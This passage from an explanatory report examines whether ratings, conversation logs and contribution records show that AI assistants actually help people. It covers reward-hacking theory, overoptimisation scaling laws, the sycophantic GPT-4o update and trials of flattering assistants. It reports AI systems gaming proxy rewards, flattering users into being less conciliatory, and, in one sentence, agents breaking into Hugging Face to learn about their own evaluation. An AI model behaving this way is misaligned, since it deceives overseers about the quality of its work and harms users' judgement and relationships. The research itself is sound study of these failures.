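At first, the proxy and the true value rise together. The proxy then keeps rising by reducing the attributes the designer left out, until those attributes can't fall any further.

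The loss is modest here because of the floor at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true value can fall below any level one cares to name, whatever algorithm the robot uses, under these assumptions:

- The robot keeps optimising one fixed proxy as far as it can go.
- Value increases with every attribute, but so does the use of some limited resource, so lowering one attribute frees something for the others.
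- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when further gains in an attribute matter less and less.
- At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

The third assumption is plausible for flourishing, since a tenth friendly chat in a day adds less than the first. The choice of domains then determines what a system trained on a flourishing index might sacrifice. The first assumption is less realistic, because developers stop training and revise their measures. A complete list of attributes would not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to an agent whose objective includes all the attributes people care about, and finds conditions under which that objective can still be catastrophic.

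### When one reward can safely replace another

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when optimising a proxy could make things worse. They call two reward functions "hackable" if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward.

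In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth more to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot follows fixed plans, but it may not be safe if the robot acts partly at random, because the robot then has more options.

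| Policy | Proxy (attic and bedroom) | True reward (all three rooms) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean the attic with probability 0.4, and always clean the kitchen | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The first policy scores higher on the proxy, but the owner prefers the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, among all policies that may act at random, two reward functions will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same expected reward. Expected reward depends linearly on how often the agent takes each action in each state, so if two reward functions make different trade-offs, some small change in policy will raise one and lower the other. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not remove the problem.

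The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step, but nothing about how the environment works. If there are only finitely many policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) has since identified. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so this finite-policy result has little relevance to them.

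Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A robot learning to wash dishes might pass over a policy that would have solved climate change, and its proxy would then count as hackable, though nobody would call this a failure of the proxy. Hackability is also "far from a guarantee of hacking". A system trained on a hackable proxy could still be ε-aligned in Brown and colleagues' sense, because neither property implies the other. But the theorem rules out proving a proxy safe from its form alone. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a safe setting, then validating the policy before release.

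### How far optimisation helps

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the rise and fall directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and called its scores the "gold" reward. They then trained smaller reward models as proxies, using pairs of answers in which the large model had labelled the better one.

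In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Larger values of *n* mean stronger optimisation, and the resulting KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Writing *d* for its square root, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The slope is α − 2βd, so true reward peaks at *d* = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β, and falls back to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would come at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. Choosing the best of 24 million would give no more true reward than taking the first answer, though the proxy score would be far higher.

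Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, true reward also rose and then fell, but followed a slightly different formula. They attribute α partly to regressional Goodhart and β mainly to extremal Goodhart, since the simple noise described above could never make true reward fall. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the decline.

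This finding came from models in the GPT-3 series, and training has changed since. Some newer methods train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in these methods too. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not eliminate it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with more recent models to find out how much additional preference data helps. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies, from the Qwen3 family, had up to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons *M* grew from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold reward a proxy could deliver grew roughly as √(log *M*). (For the smallest proxies, log *M* fitted about as well, but *M* and √*M* did not.)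 Their theory gives an upper limit on the gain that also grows as √(log *M*), so doubling the limit for 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. The amount of optimisation that the data can support, measured by KL divergence, grows only as log *M*.

The trend held when a third of the labels were wrong, which is encouraging for anyone who relies on noisy ratings. But Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written. They left training a model and testing with human preferences to future work.

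In both experiments, the gold model stands for the people who give the ratings, so the results cover only the gap between a proxy and those ratings. Neither experiment tests whether the ratings match what is good for people, which is also a limitation and matters more for flourishing. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their models were too weak to game a proxy deliberately and that the formulas might not hold for models that could. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to find out about their own evaluation, which suggests that some models can now game a proxy deliberately.

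### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how the second gap can arise in a real product. OpenAI trains its models by having them write answers, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect how the trained model behaves.

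The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and the company thinks this probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

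OpenAI also used the ratings as evidence for releasing the update. In the live comparison, it looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to win approval should do well on such a test whether or not it is good for users, so the good result was weaker evidence than it seemed. The expert testers' impressions, which had not been used in training, correctly suggested a problem. OpenAI had not asked the testers to look for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk before and its rules for model behaviour discouraged it.

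The ratings' share of the damage is uncertain, because OpenAI describes several interacting changes and reports no experiment that removed only the new signal. The company has since made sycophancy tests part of its release process, and says it will block launches over concerns about behaviour even when the numbers look good.

It also planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight, which should help reduce flattery that people tire of. But long-term satisfaction is another proxy. Ruth would score highly on it because she has been content for five years, even though she has lost touch with her choir.

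### Where proxies still work

Developers have trained useful assistants on imperfect measures for years, so the theorems can't mean that every proxy fails. Skalse and colleagues accept that reward hacking has usually been avoidable in practice with some care. They cite Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards for nine settings and found that optimising them led to hacking in five.

One remedy is to stop optimizing the proxy early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward, which stood in for the true value, rose before it fell, and a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping sooner. The researchers could locate the peak because they could compute the gold reward at every point. It is harder to know when to stop if the true value is how someone's next twenty years will go, because nobody can compute a gold reward for that.

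A developer can also keep updating the measure with fresh feedback. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, and collecting new feedback for each, should raise true reward by β*d* log *k*, assuming the constants stay the same from round to round. Updating the measure this way does not reduce regressional error.

In a related result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the person regularly resets the proxy to the attributes that matter most to her at that moment, each round improves her situation. The proof assumes that the robot changes the world slowly and wastes nothing. If it may waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. The person must also be able to see how the attributes outside the proxy are changing, which is feasible for diversity of content but much harder for friendships that fade over years.

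Some weaker guarantees are possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy and proves that the corrected version is unhackable on a set of just two policies, the one that is best by that proxy and a trusted reference policy. If the new policy then scores higher than the reference on the proxy, it is no worse than the reference under the true reward. The guarantee does not rule out missing a better policy.

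Using several measures helps when their errors are independent. In the earlier example, a single rating of 4 meant an expected value of 2. If four such ratings with independent errors average 4, the error variance of the average is a quarter as large, and the expected value is 4/1.25 = 3.2. If half of each error's variance is common to all four, perhaps because every rater enjoys flattery, the expected value is only about 2.5, and even an unlimited number of ratings averaging 4 could not raise it above 2.7. Real measures often share errors. Aouad and colleagues cite work showing that combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation. One of the papers they cite, by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that it does not eliminate reward hacking.

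A measure that plays no part in training avoids part of this problem, because training has not selected for behaviour that exploits it. The expert testers in the GPT-4o case are a single example. Such a measure can gradually lose its independence. If a developer uses it to choose between ten finished versions, she applies little selection pressure and the measure remains informative. If she keeps adjusting the training until the model passes, she is optimising for that measure too, and will need to treat its results with the same caution as the ratings.

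## Do ratings and conversation logs show that users are better off?

Ratings can mislead even if no developer trains on them, because users give a thumbs-up before they can judge the conversation's consequences. Sharma and colleagues searched Claude's conversation records for signs of possible harm and, in a second sample, checked how users had rated conversations with such signs.

### Searching transcripts for harm

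Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Any of these could have happened to Ruth, the retired teacher who stopped going to her choir. The assistant might have convinced her, wrongly, that the other singers disliked her. It might have told her that old friendships aren't worth the trouble, and she might have believed it without thinking it through. Or it might have written her a resignation letter colder than any she would have written herself.

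This definition covers much less than flourishing. A woman who values close friendships may see her situation clearly and act on her values, yet be lonely because her friends have moved away. Sharma and colleagues would not call her disempowered. So a log with no disempowerment would not show that users' lives were going well.

For the most part, Sharma and colleagues could measure only the potential for disempowerment, which they compare to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls access to medicines and shapes what the patient understands about his own health, so she could disempower him. Whether she does depends on whether she acts in what he considers his best interest. Similarly, a user who asks an assistant to settle a moral question creates the potential for disempowerment, but she may get the answer she would have reached herself.

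Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining conversations' potential for each of the three kinds of distortion, from "none" to "severe". Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild distortion of reality, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counted as severe. When the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

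More than 95% of Opus's grades were within one level of a human's grade. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since "mild" counts as agreement when a person would choose "moderate". The first filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues therefore warn against treating their rates as precise.

Each kind of severe potential for disempowerment appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but rates differed widely between subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 5% of those about health and less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, so the overall rate largely reflects people who were writing code.

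### How users rated those conversations

The second sample contained more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion were rated thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of distortion.

When there were signs of actual harm, ratings were well below average if users had acted against their values or made judgements that were not their own, but above average if they had come to believe something false. Sharma and colleagues point out that the evidence for the first two kinds of harm often includes an expression of regret, so those users were already unhappy when they gave their rating. A user who thinks the assistant has helped him uncover a conspiracy is grateful. Thumbs-down ratings can therefore reveal harm that users have noticed, but they are little help in finding false beliefs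 that users still think are true.

The high ratings for potentially harmful conversations are harder to interpret. Many of these users may have given high ratings because they received good advice about a painful break-up. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, so it may reflect something other than the worrying part. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that encouraged them to use their own judgement. But the pattern held within each subject, so people rating conversations about relationships generously can't be the whole explanation. At a minimum, a developer can't use high ratings to rule out this kind of harm.

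Anthropic also trains preference models, which score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from up to 32 left the share of disempowering answers about the same, so the scores did not reflect users' apparent preference for such answers or correct for it.

Over the year, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have caused the increase, but users may also have become more willing to confide in an assistant, or different people may have started giving ratings. For example, as models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people will leave a rating to complain about one. Sharma and colleagues could not separate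 these explanations, because logs don't show how the same people would have fared with a different assistant or with none.

### Trials of flattering assistants

Researchers can estimate what would have happened with a different assistant by assigning people to assistants at random. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) used this method to study flattery. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

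In the main experiment, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their past with an assistant that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. Those who got the endorsement rated the assistant's answers 9% higher in quality. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale. In another experiment, 804 people read a single answer about an invented quarrel, and those who read the flattering answer were 28% less willing to repair the relationship.

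Participants reported these intentions within minutes, and nobody checked who later apologised. No outsider had judged who was at fault in the 800 real quarrels, so some participants may have been right not to back down. Still, a developer who chose between the two versions by their ratings would have picked the one that made people less conciliatory.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults, assigning each to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant were to have 12 conversations about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where the user was considering or had already done something unwise. Throughout the trial, people with the flattering version found the conversations more helpful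 and felt better after them than people with the other two versions did.

Despite these good impressions, the three versions had similar effects on emotional well-being. People who used the flattering version ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one. They averaged 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a small difference of a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.20). Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

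The researchers suggest that an assistant's effortless understanding makes friends and family seem worse by comparison. People who used the neutral version felt better understood by other people than by the assistant, by 0.56 points. With the flattering version, the gap was 0.13 points. The explanation is plausible, but satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the result needs replication. The evidence that helpfulness ratings did not predict a benefit is firmer, because people rated the flattering version as more helpful throughout, yet it had no advantage on any later measure.

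Letting users choose would not solve the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues had another 500 people try all three versions without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one.

### Trials of warmth, advice and personalisation

Kirk and colleagues also tracked how much people liked the assistants over a four-week trial comparing warm, relationship-seeking versions with cold ones. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown fonder of the cold ones. Ratings from a first conversation would therefore have overstated how much people would enjoy warmth a month later, and whether warmth was good for them is a separate question.

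People with warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. Across the whole trial, 23% of participants became more attached to their assistant while liking it less. The warm versions made this pattern somewhat more common, adding one case for every 23 people.

Kirk and colleagues found no clear benefit of warmth to psychosocial health, and their estimates were fairly precise. For emotional health, the estimated effect was zero (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). For loneliness and social connection, the estimated benefit was 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10). A large average benefit or harm over four weeks is therefore unlikely.

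The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy debates. In the first session, people with personal topics liked the assistant more, by 3.9 points, but after four weeks their emotional health was slightly worse than the policy group's, by 0.06 standard deviations. The policy discussions may have done some good and the personal ones nothing, since the policy group's emotional health was better than that of people who had only one conversation, while the personal group's was about the same. This comparison is weaker, though, because people were not randomly assigned to have one conversation or a month of them.

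Users may also get practical help that isn't reflected in how much they like the assistant. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either their hobbies or a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the assistant's advice, as did 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies.

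Just after the conversation, well-being was slightly lower in the advice group than in the hobby group, by 0.09 on the study's combined score. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Giving the assistant personal details about the user raised later well-being by 0.05 compared with advice without them, but not above the hobby group's level. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so these results can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

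Advice that seems good may still have little effect on people's lives. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked language models' advice above the top-voted advice on Reddit, including on effectiveness. The experts judged the text, whereas Luettgau and colleagues asked people how they felt weeks later.

The hobby group also shows why a comparison matters when judging harm to individuals. By the follow-up, about 6% to 8% of participants scored clearly worse on short questionnaires for depression and anxiety, including more than a hundred people in the advice group. The rate was about the same among people who had talked about gardening or football, but a researcher with only the advice group's records might have blamed the chatbot's advice.

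In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked to an assistant about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the assistant had no information about the user, another had summaries of earlier conversations, and a third had the user's answers to a long survey. All three came to seem more useful and competent, and people felt closer to them, at about the same rate whether or not the assistant was personalised. Perceived usefulness rose by about 0.12 standard deviations a day.

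Meanwhile, people using the first two versions became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. People whose assistant had their survey answers did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts. The trial had no group without an assistant, so some of the changes may come from answering the same questions again. The reported outcomes also don't include well-being, so we can't tell from this trial whether the growing sense of usefulness came before any real benefit. Usage logs from the five days would have recorded people sharing more about themselves each day, but not that they had become less comfortable asking a friend for advice.

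### When an early result can replace a later one

A developer might hope to use ratings as a surrogate outcome for later well-being, much as medical researchers use a blood test in place of survival. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict standard for such a surrogate. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the later outcome, and the two must be related. In addition,

$$P(Y \mid S, Z) = P(Y \mid S),$$

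where *Z* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the later outcome. If *S* is a user's rating, this means that once we know the rating, knowing which assistant she used tells us nothing more about how her life will go. The whole effect of the assistant has to show up in the rating.

Even when a surrogate correlates with an outcome, improving the surrogate can make the outcome worse. Heart-attack patients with certain irregular heartbeats die more often, so doctors used to give them drugs that suppressed those heartbeats. But in a large trial, patients who took either of two such drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

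The same thing could happen with ratings. Suppose a developer randomly gives 1,000 people its old assistant and another 1,000 a more flattering one, then measures their well-being a year later on a scale from 0 to 10. With the old assistant, 600 contented people score 8 and give a thumbs-up, while 400 less contented people score 6 and don't. In the other group, flattery leads 200 of the 400 less contented people to give a thumbs-up too. But the new assistant also lowers everyone's well-being by half a point, perhaps because people who are always told they are right don't make up after quarrels.

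| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People who give a thumbs-up | 600 | 800 |
| Their average well-being | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Average well-being of the others | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Average well-being of everyone | 7.2 | 6.7 |

Approval rises from 60% with the old assistant to 80% with the new one, and with both, people who approve are better off than those who don't. From the old assistant's figures, the developer would forecast an average well-being of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6 for the new one. The actual average is 6.7, down from 7.2 with the old assistant. Ratings and well-being are correlated in this example because contented people are easier to please, so pleasing more people doesn't make them more contented. Prentice's condition fails because people who approve score 8 with the old assistant and 7 with the new one.

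Kirk and colleagues' results fail a related test, Prentice's definition of a surrogate, under which a treatment that changes the surrogate should also change the outcome. Warmth had a large effect on how engaging people found the first session but no detectable effect on their emotional health a month later. So that first impression was not a valid surrogate for emotional health in this trial, unless warmth affected emotional health too little for the trial to detect.

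Following advice may not be a better surrogate for well-being, even though it involves doing something. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, people who said they had followed the advice had gained 0.11 more well-being by the follow-up than people who had not. But the difference was larger, 0.17, among people who received advice about their hobbies. Perhaps acting on any advice helps, or perhaps people who are ready to change their lives both follow advice and feel better.

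Even if following advice were the cause, the benefit would be tiny. Discussing a problem raised the share of people who followed advice by 16 percentage points, and 0.16 × 0.11 is less than 0.02. The trial's interval for the difference in well-being, −0.07 to 0.04, includes a benefit of that size. These results can't rule out following advice as a surrogate for well-being, but they show that a figure such as "75% followed the advice" implies little about well-being.

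### Combining several early measurements

A single rating is unlikely to capture everything an assistant does to someone. In 2019, the economist Susan Athey and three colleagues proposed combining many early measurements into a "surrogate index". Researchers start with people whom someone has already followed for years. From these people's early measurements *S* and background *X*, the researchers estimate the later outcome to expect:

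$$h(S,X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S, X].$$

They then run a short trial, calculate *h* for each participant, and estimate the long-term effect as the difference between the two groups' averages. Athey and her colleagues tested this on a Californian job-training programme. Employment during the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

The index works only if the early measurements together capture the whole effect on the later outcome. In the example of the flattering assistant, the developer could add a question about whether people had made up after recent quarrels. That would correct the forecast if unrepaired quarrels were the only way flattery did harm, but the developer would have to suspect this harm beforehand to ask about it. The developer could also measure sadness when a conversation ends and comfort with asking friends for advice,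 but none of the trials described here ran long enough to show whether either predicts well-being years later.

The relationship between early and later measurements must also be the same in the new trial as in the older group. This is more plausible for jobs, which change little from one decade to the next, than for AI assistants, because a new assistant may affect people in ways that earlier ones did not. For example, someone who enjoyed talking to a stiff chatbot with little memory in 2023 may have had an active social life and a passing curiosity, while the same enjoyment of a warm assistant that remembers everything could be a sign of loneliness. And if a developer trains its models to raise the index, the index, like other proxies, may rise without users being better off.

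### How long the trials would have to be

The longest of these trials lasted four weeks, while Ruth's evening conversations span five years. Over that time, small effects could build up, or they could fade as people get used to an assistant, as the appeal of warmth did. Drawbacks may also appear before benefits. A student whose assistant makes him work out the answers may be more frustrated after a month but more capable after a year, so a short trial could also lead people to reject an assistant that does its users good.

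A trial needs about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, though adjusting for starting scores reduces that number. An effect of this size would hardly matter to one person but could matter across hundreds of millions of users. Kirk and colleagues lost 11% of their participants in four weeks. At that rate, only about 22% would remain after a year, and they might be the ones who were getting on well with the assistant. A yearly survey would keep more people than daily sessions did, and the flourishing questionnaire already exists for this purpose.

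A comparison group that doesn't use AI would be hard to maintain for five years. A third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the year before the trial. Researchers can't stop people from using other assistants for that long, so a long trial would more realistically compare two versions of an assistant than compare users with non-users.

Developers also replace their models within months, so a five-year trial of one model would end long after most people had stopped using it. Kirk and colleagues, and Ibrahim and colleagues, partly avoided this problem by varying one behaviour, such as warmth or flattery, while keeping the underlying model the same. Researchers could maintain that difference for years, even as the models changed. They would then learn what years of flattery do to people, and developers could test each new model for flattery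 before releasing it.

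## Do records of an AI's contributions show that it did good?

A developer that can't wait years for a trial already has another kind of evidence in the record of the code its system wrote, the bugs it fixed and the discoveries it helped make. This record is harder to fake than professed values, because a bug fix has to work and anyone with the code can check whether it does. The record also covers work done outside a conversation, which ratings and transcripts mostly miss.

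To conclude from a record of an AI's contributions that it did good, someone has to show that the logged activity produced something useful, that the AI made a difference to the result, and that people were better off for it. Researchers have studied the first two questions most closely in software, because programmers log nearly everything they do.

### From activity to useful output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging it adds the change to the program. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

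He and colleagues found little sign that developers had met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. New features and bug fixes also grew faster than the total. The researchers add that these checks "do not show the value of the added code". Without the company's issue tracker, for example, they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or ones that AI had just introduced.

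A merged change from 2026 is also weaker evidence than one from 2024 that a person examined the work and wanted it. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss problems that build up slowly.

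Human review is often missing elsewhere too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79.0% of merged pull requests written by people with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in the public code of 224 organisations, people reviewed AI pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may have caused it.

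*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the work further, towards software that people can install. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compares developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

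| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption (1 = before) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review, combine and release the code. They fitted a simple model of this to the autocomplete figures. With their fitted values, the standard formula for each stage is

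$$y = \left(0.75\,x^{-3} + 0.25\,h^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where *x* is the input from the stage before and *h* is human effort, both relative to their levels before AI. Autocomplete raised lines of code to 3.28 times their old level. If human effort stays at 1, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, and the researchers observed 1.51. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files only to 1.59. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and newer agents beat its predictions at several stages because they also do some of the later work. The gap between code written and software released may therefore narrow.

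More software doesn't necessarily lead to more use. The number of new apps on Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise on the Apple, Google or Chrome stores, judging by ratings for Apple and downloads for Google and Chrome. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

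These are trends across whole marketplaces, so they don't show how AI changed the use of any one developer's apps. People may also need time to find good apps, and the stores don't carry software that companies write for themselves. Still, these figures don't support the inference that the near-tripling of commits benefited the public.

### Credit and difference

Suppose a person alone would produce work worth 6, an AI alone 2, and the two together 10. Without the AI, the work would be worth 6, so the AI's marginal contribution is 4. By the same reasoning, the person's is 8. These add up to 12, more than the 10 they share credit for, because both figures include the gain from working together.

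The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids this by averaging what each participant adds over every order in which they could join:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(\text{those before } i,\ \text{and } i) - v(\text{those before } i)\big].$$

Here *n* is the number of participants and *v* is the value that a group can produce.

| Who joins first | AI adds | Person adds |
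|---|---|---|
| AI | 2 | 8 |
| Person | 4 | 6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 7 |

It is the only rule that divides the whole value, gives nothing to those who add nothing, treats equal contributors equally, and assigns credit that adds up across separate pieces of work. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, prove that this remains true when the same result could have come about in other ways, and that such a rule must ignore those other ways.

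That makes it a poor measure of the difference the AI made. If a rival model would have done the job equally well at the same price, the person would have produced 10 without this AI, so it made almost no difference. Its Shapley value is still 3. An analyst could add the rival as a third participant that contributes nothing beyond what the first AI does. Each AI would then get 1.33 and the person 7.33, but the rival would get as much credit as the AI that did the work.

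Fair credit can also reward a bad choice. In one kind of case that Doron-Arad and Mossel construct, a programmer can either reuse a library, producing a result worth 100, or write her own version, worth 1. Fair credit gives her 0 for reusing the library, because the result is entirely due to the library's author, and 1 for writing her own. Training an AI to increase its own share of the credit would give it the same reason to rewrite code that it should have reused.

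The number of contributions credited to an AI can be much larger than the number it added. In April 2026, the company that He and colleagues studied labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, or roughly 40 of the average developer's 44. To estimate AI's effect, the researchers compared each developer's output with her own earlier output and with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, which implies that the average developer would have opened about 30 pull requests without AI, and that AI added about 14. The estimate is uncertain because nobody assigned AI to developers at random and some other methods gave smaller effects.

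A wider study supports this. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States. According to the description of their dataset, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), this raised quarterly output by only 3.6%. Programmers would presumably have written many of those functions themselves. In a trial cited by He and colleagues, experienced open-source developers even worked 19% more slowly with AI tools from early 2025, though a log of the finished code would still have listed the AI's contributions.

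### A dispute over a discovery

In science, the comparison is harder to make because a discovery happens only once. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced a finding that the company said its agents had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for genes for reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They found more than 200,000 and picked out 20. Next to one of these, an agent noticed a repeating pattern like that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that people gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory work.

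Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same system for four years and had found the pattern more than a year earlier. The team had not published, but it had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

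If Mestre's conversations had shaped the model, he would deserve part of the credit for what Claude's agents found. Whether Claude worked independently matters much less for how much difference it made. If Mestre's account is right, biologists would have learned of the system when his team published, so they learned of it some months or years earlier because of Claude, even if its agents had no help from him.

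A complete log of the 21 hours could show which agent noticed the pattern and when, but not why the model singled it out, which may depend on its training. An independent reviewer with access to the training data could check whether it included Mestre's material. The exact instructions would help separate the scientists' contribution from Claude's, but The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's researchers did not describe them.

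Money also makes it harder to divide credit. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had helped its researchers show that bacteria and viruses can make vaults, hollow protein structures previously known from animal and plant cells. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and now advises the project, said it was hard to tell how much was due to Claude and how much to the company's enormous resources, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). A Shapley value would require estimates of what the same scientists could have found with the same budget but without Claude, and what Claude could have found without them, but nobody has tested either case.

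### Good work and a system's aims

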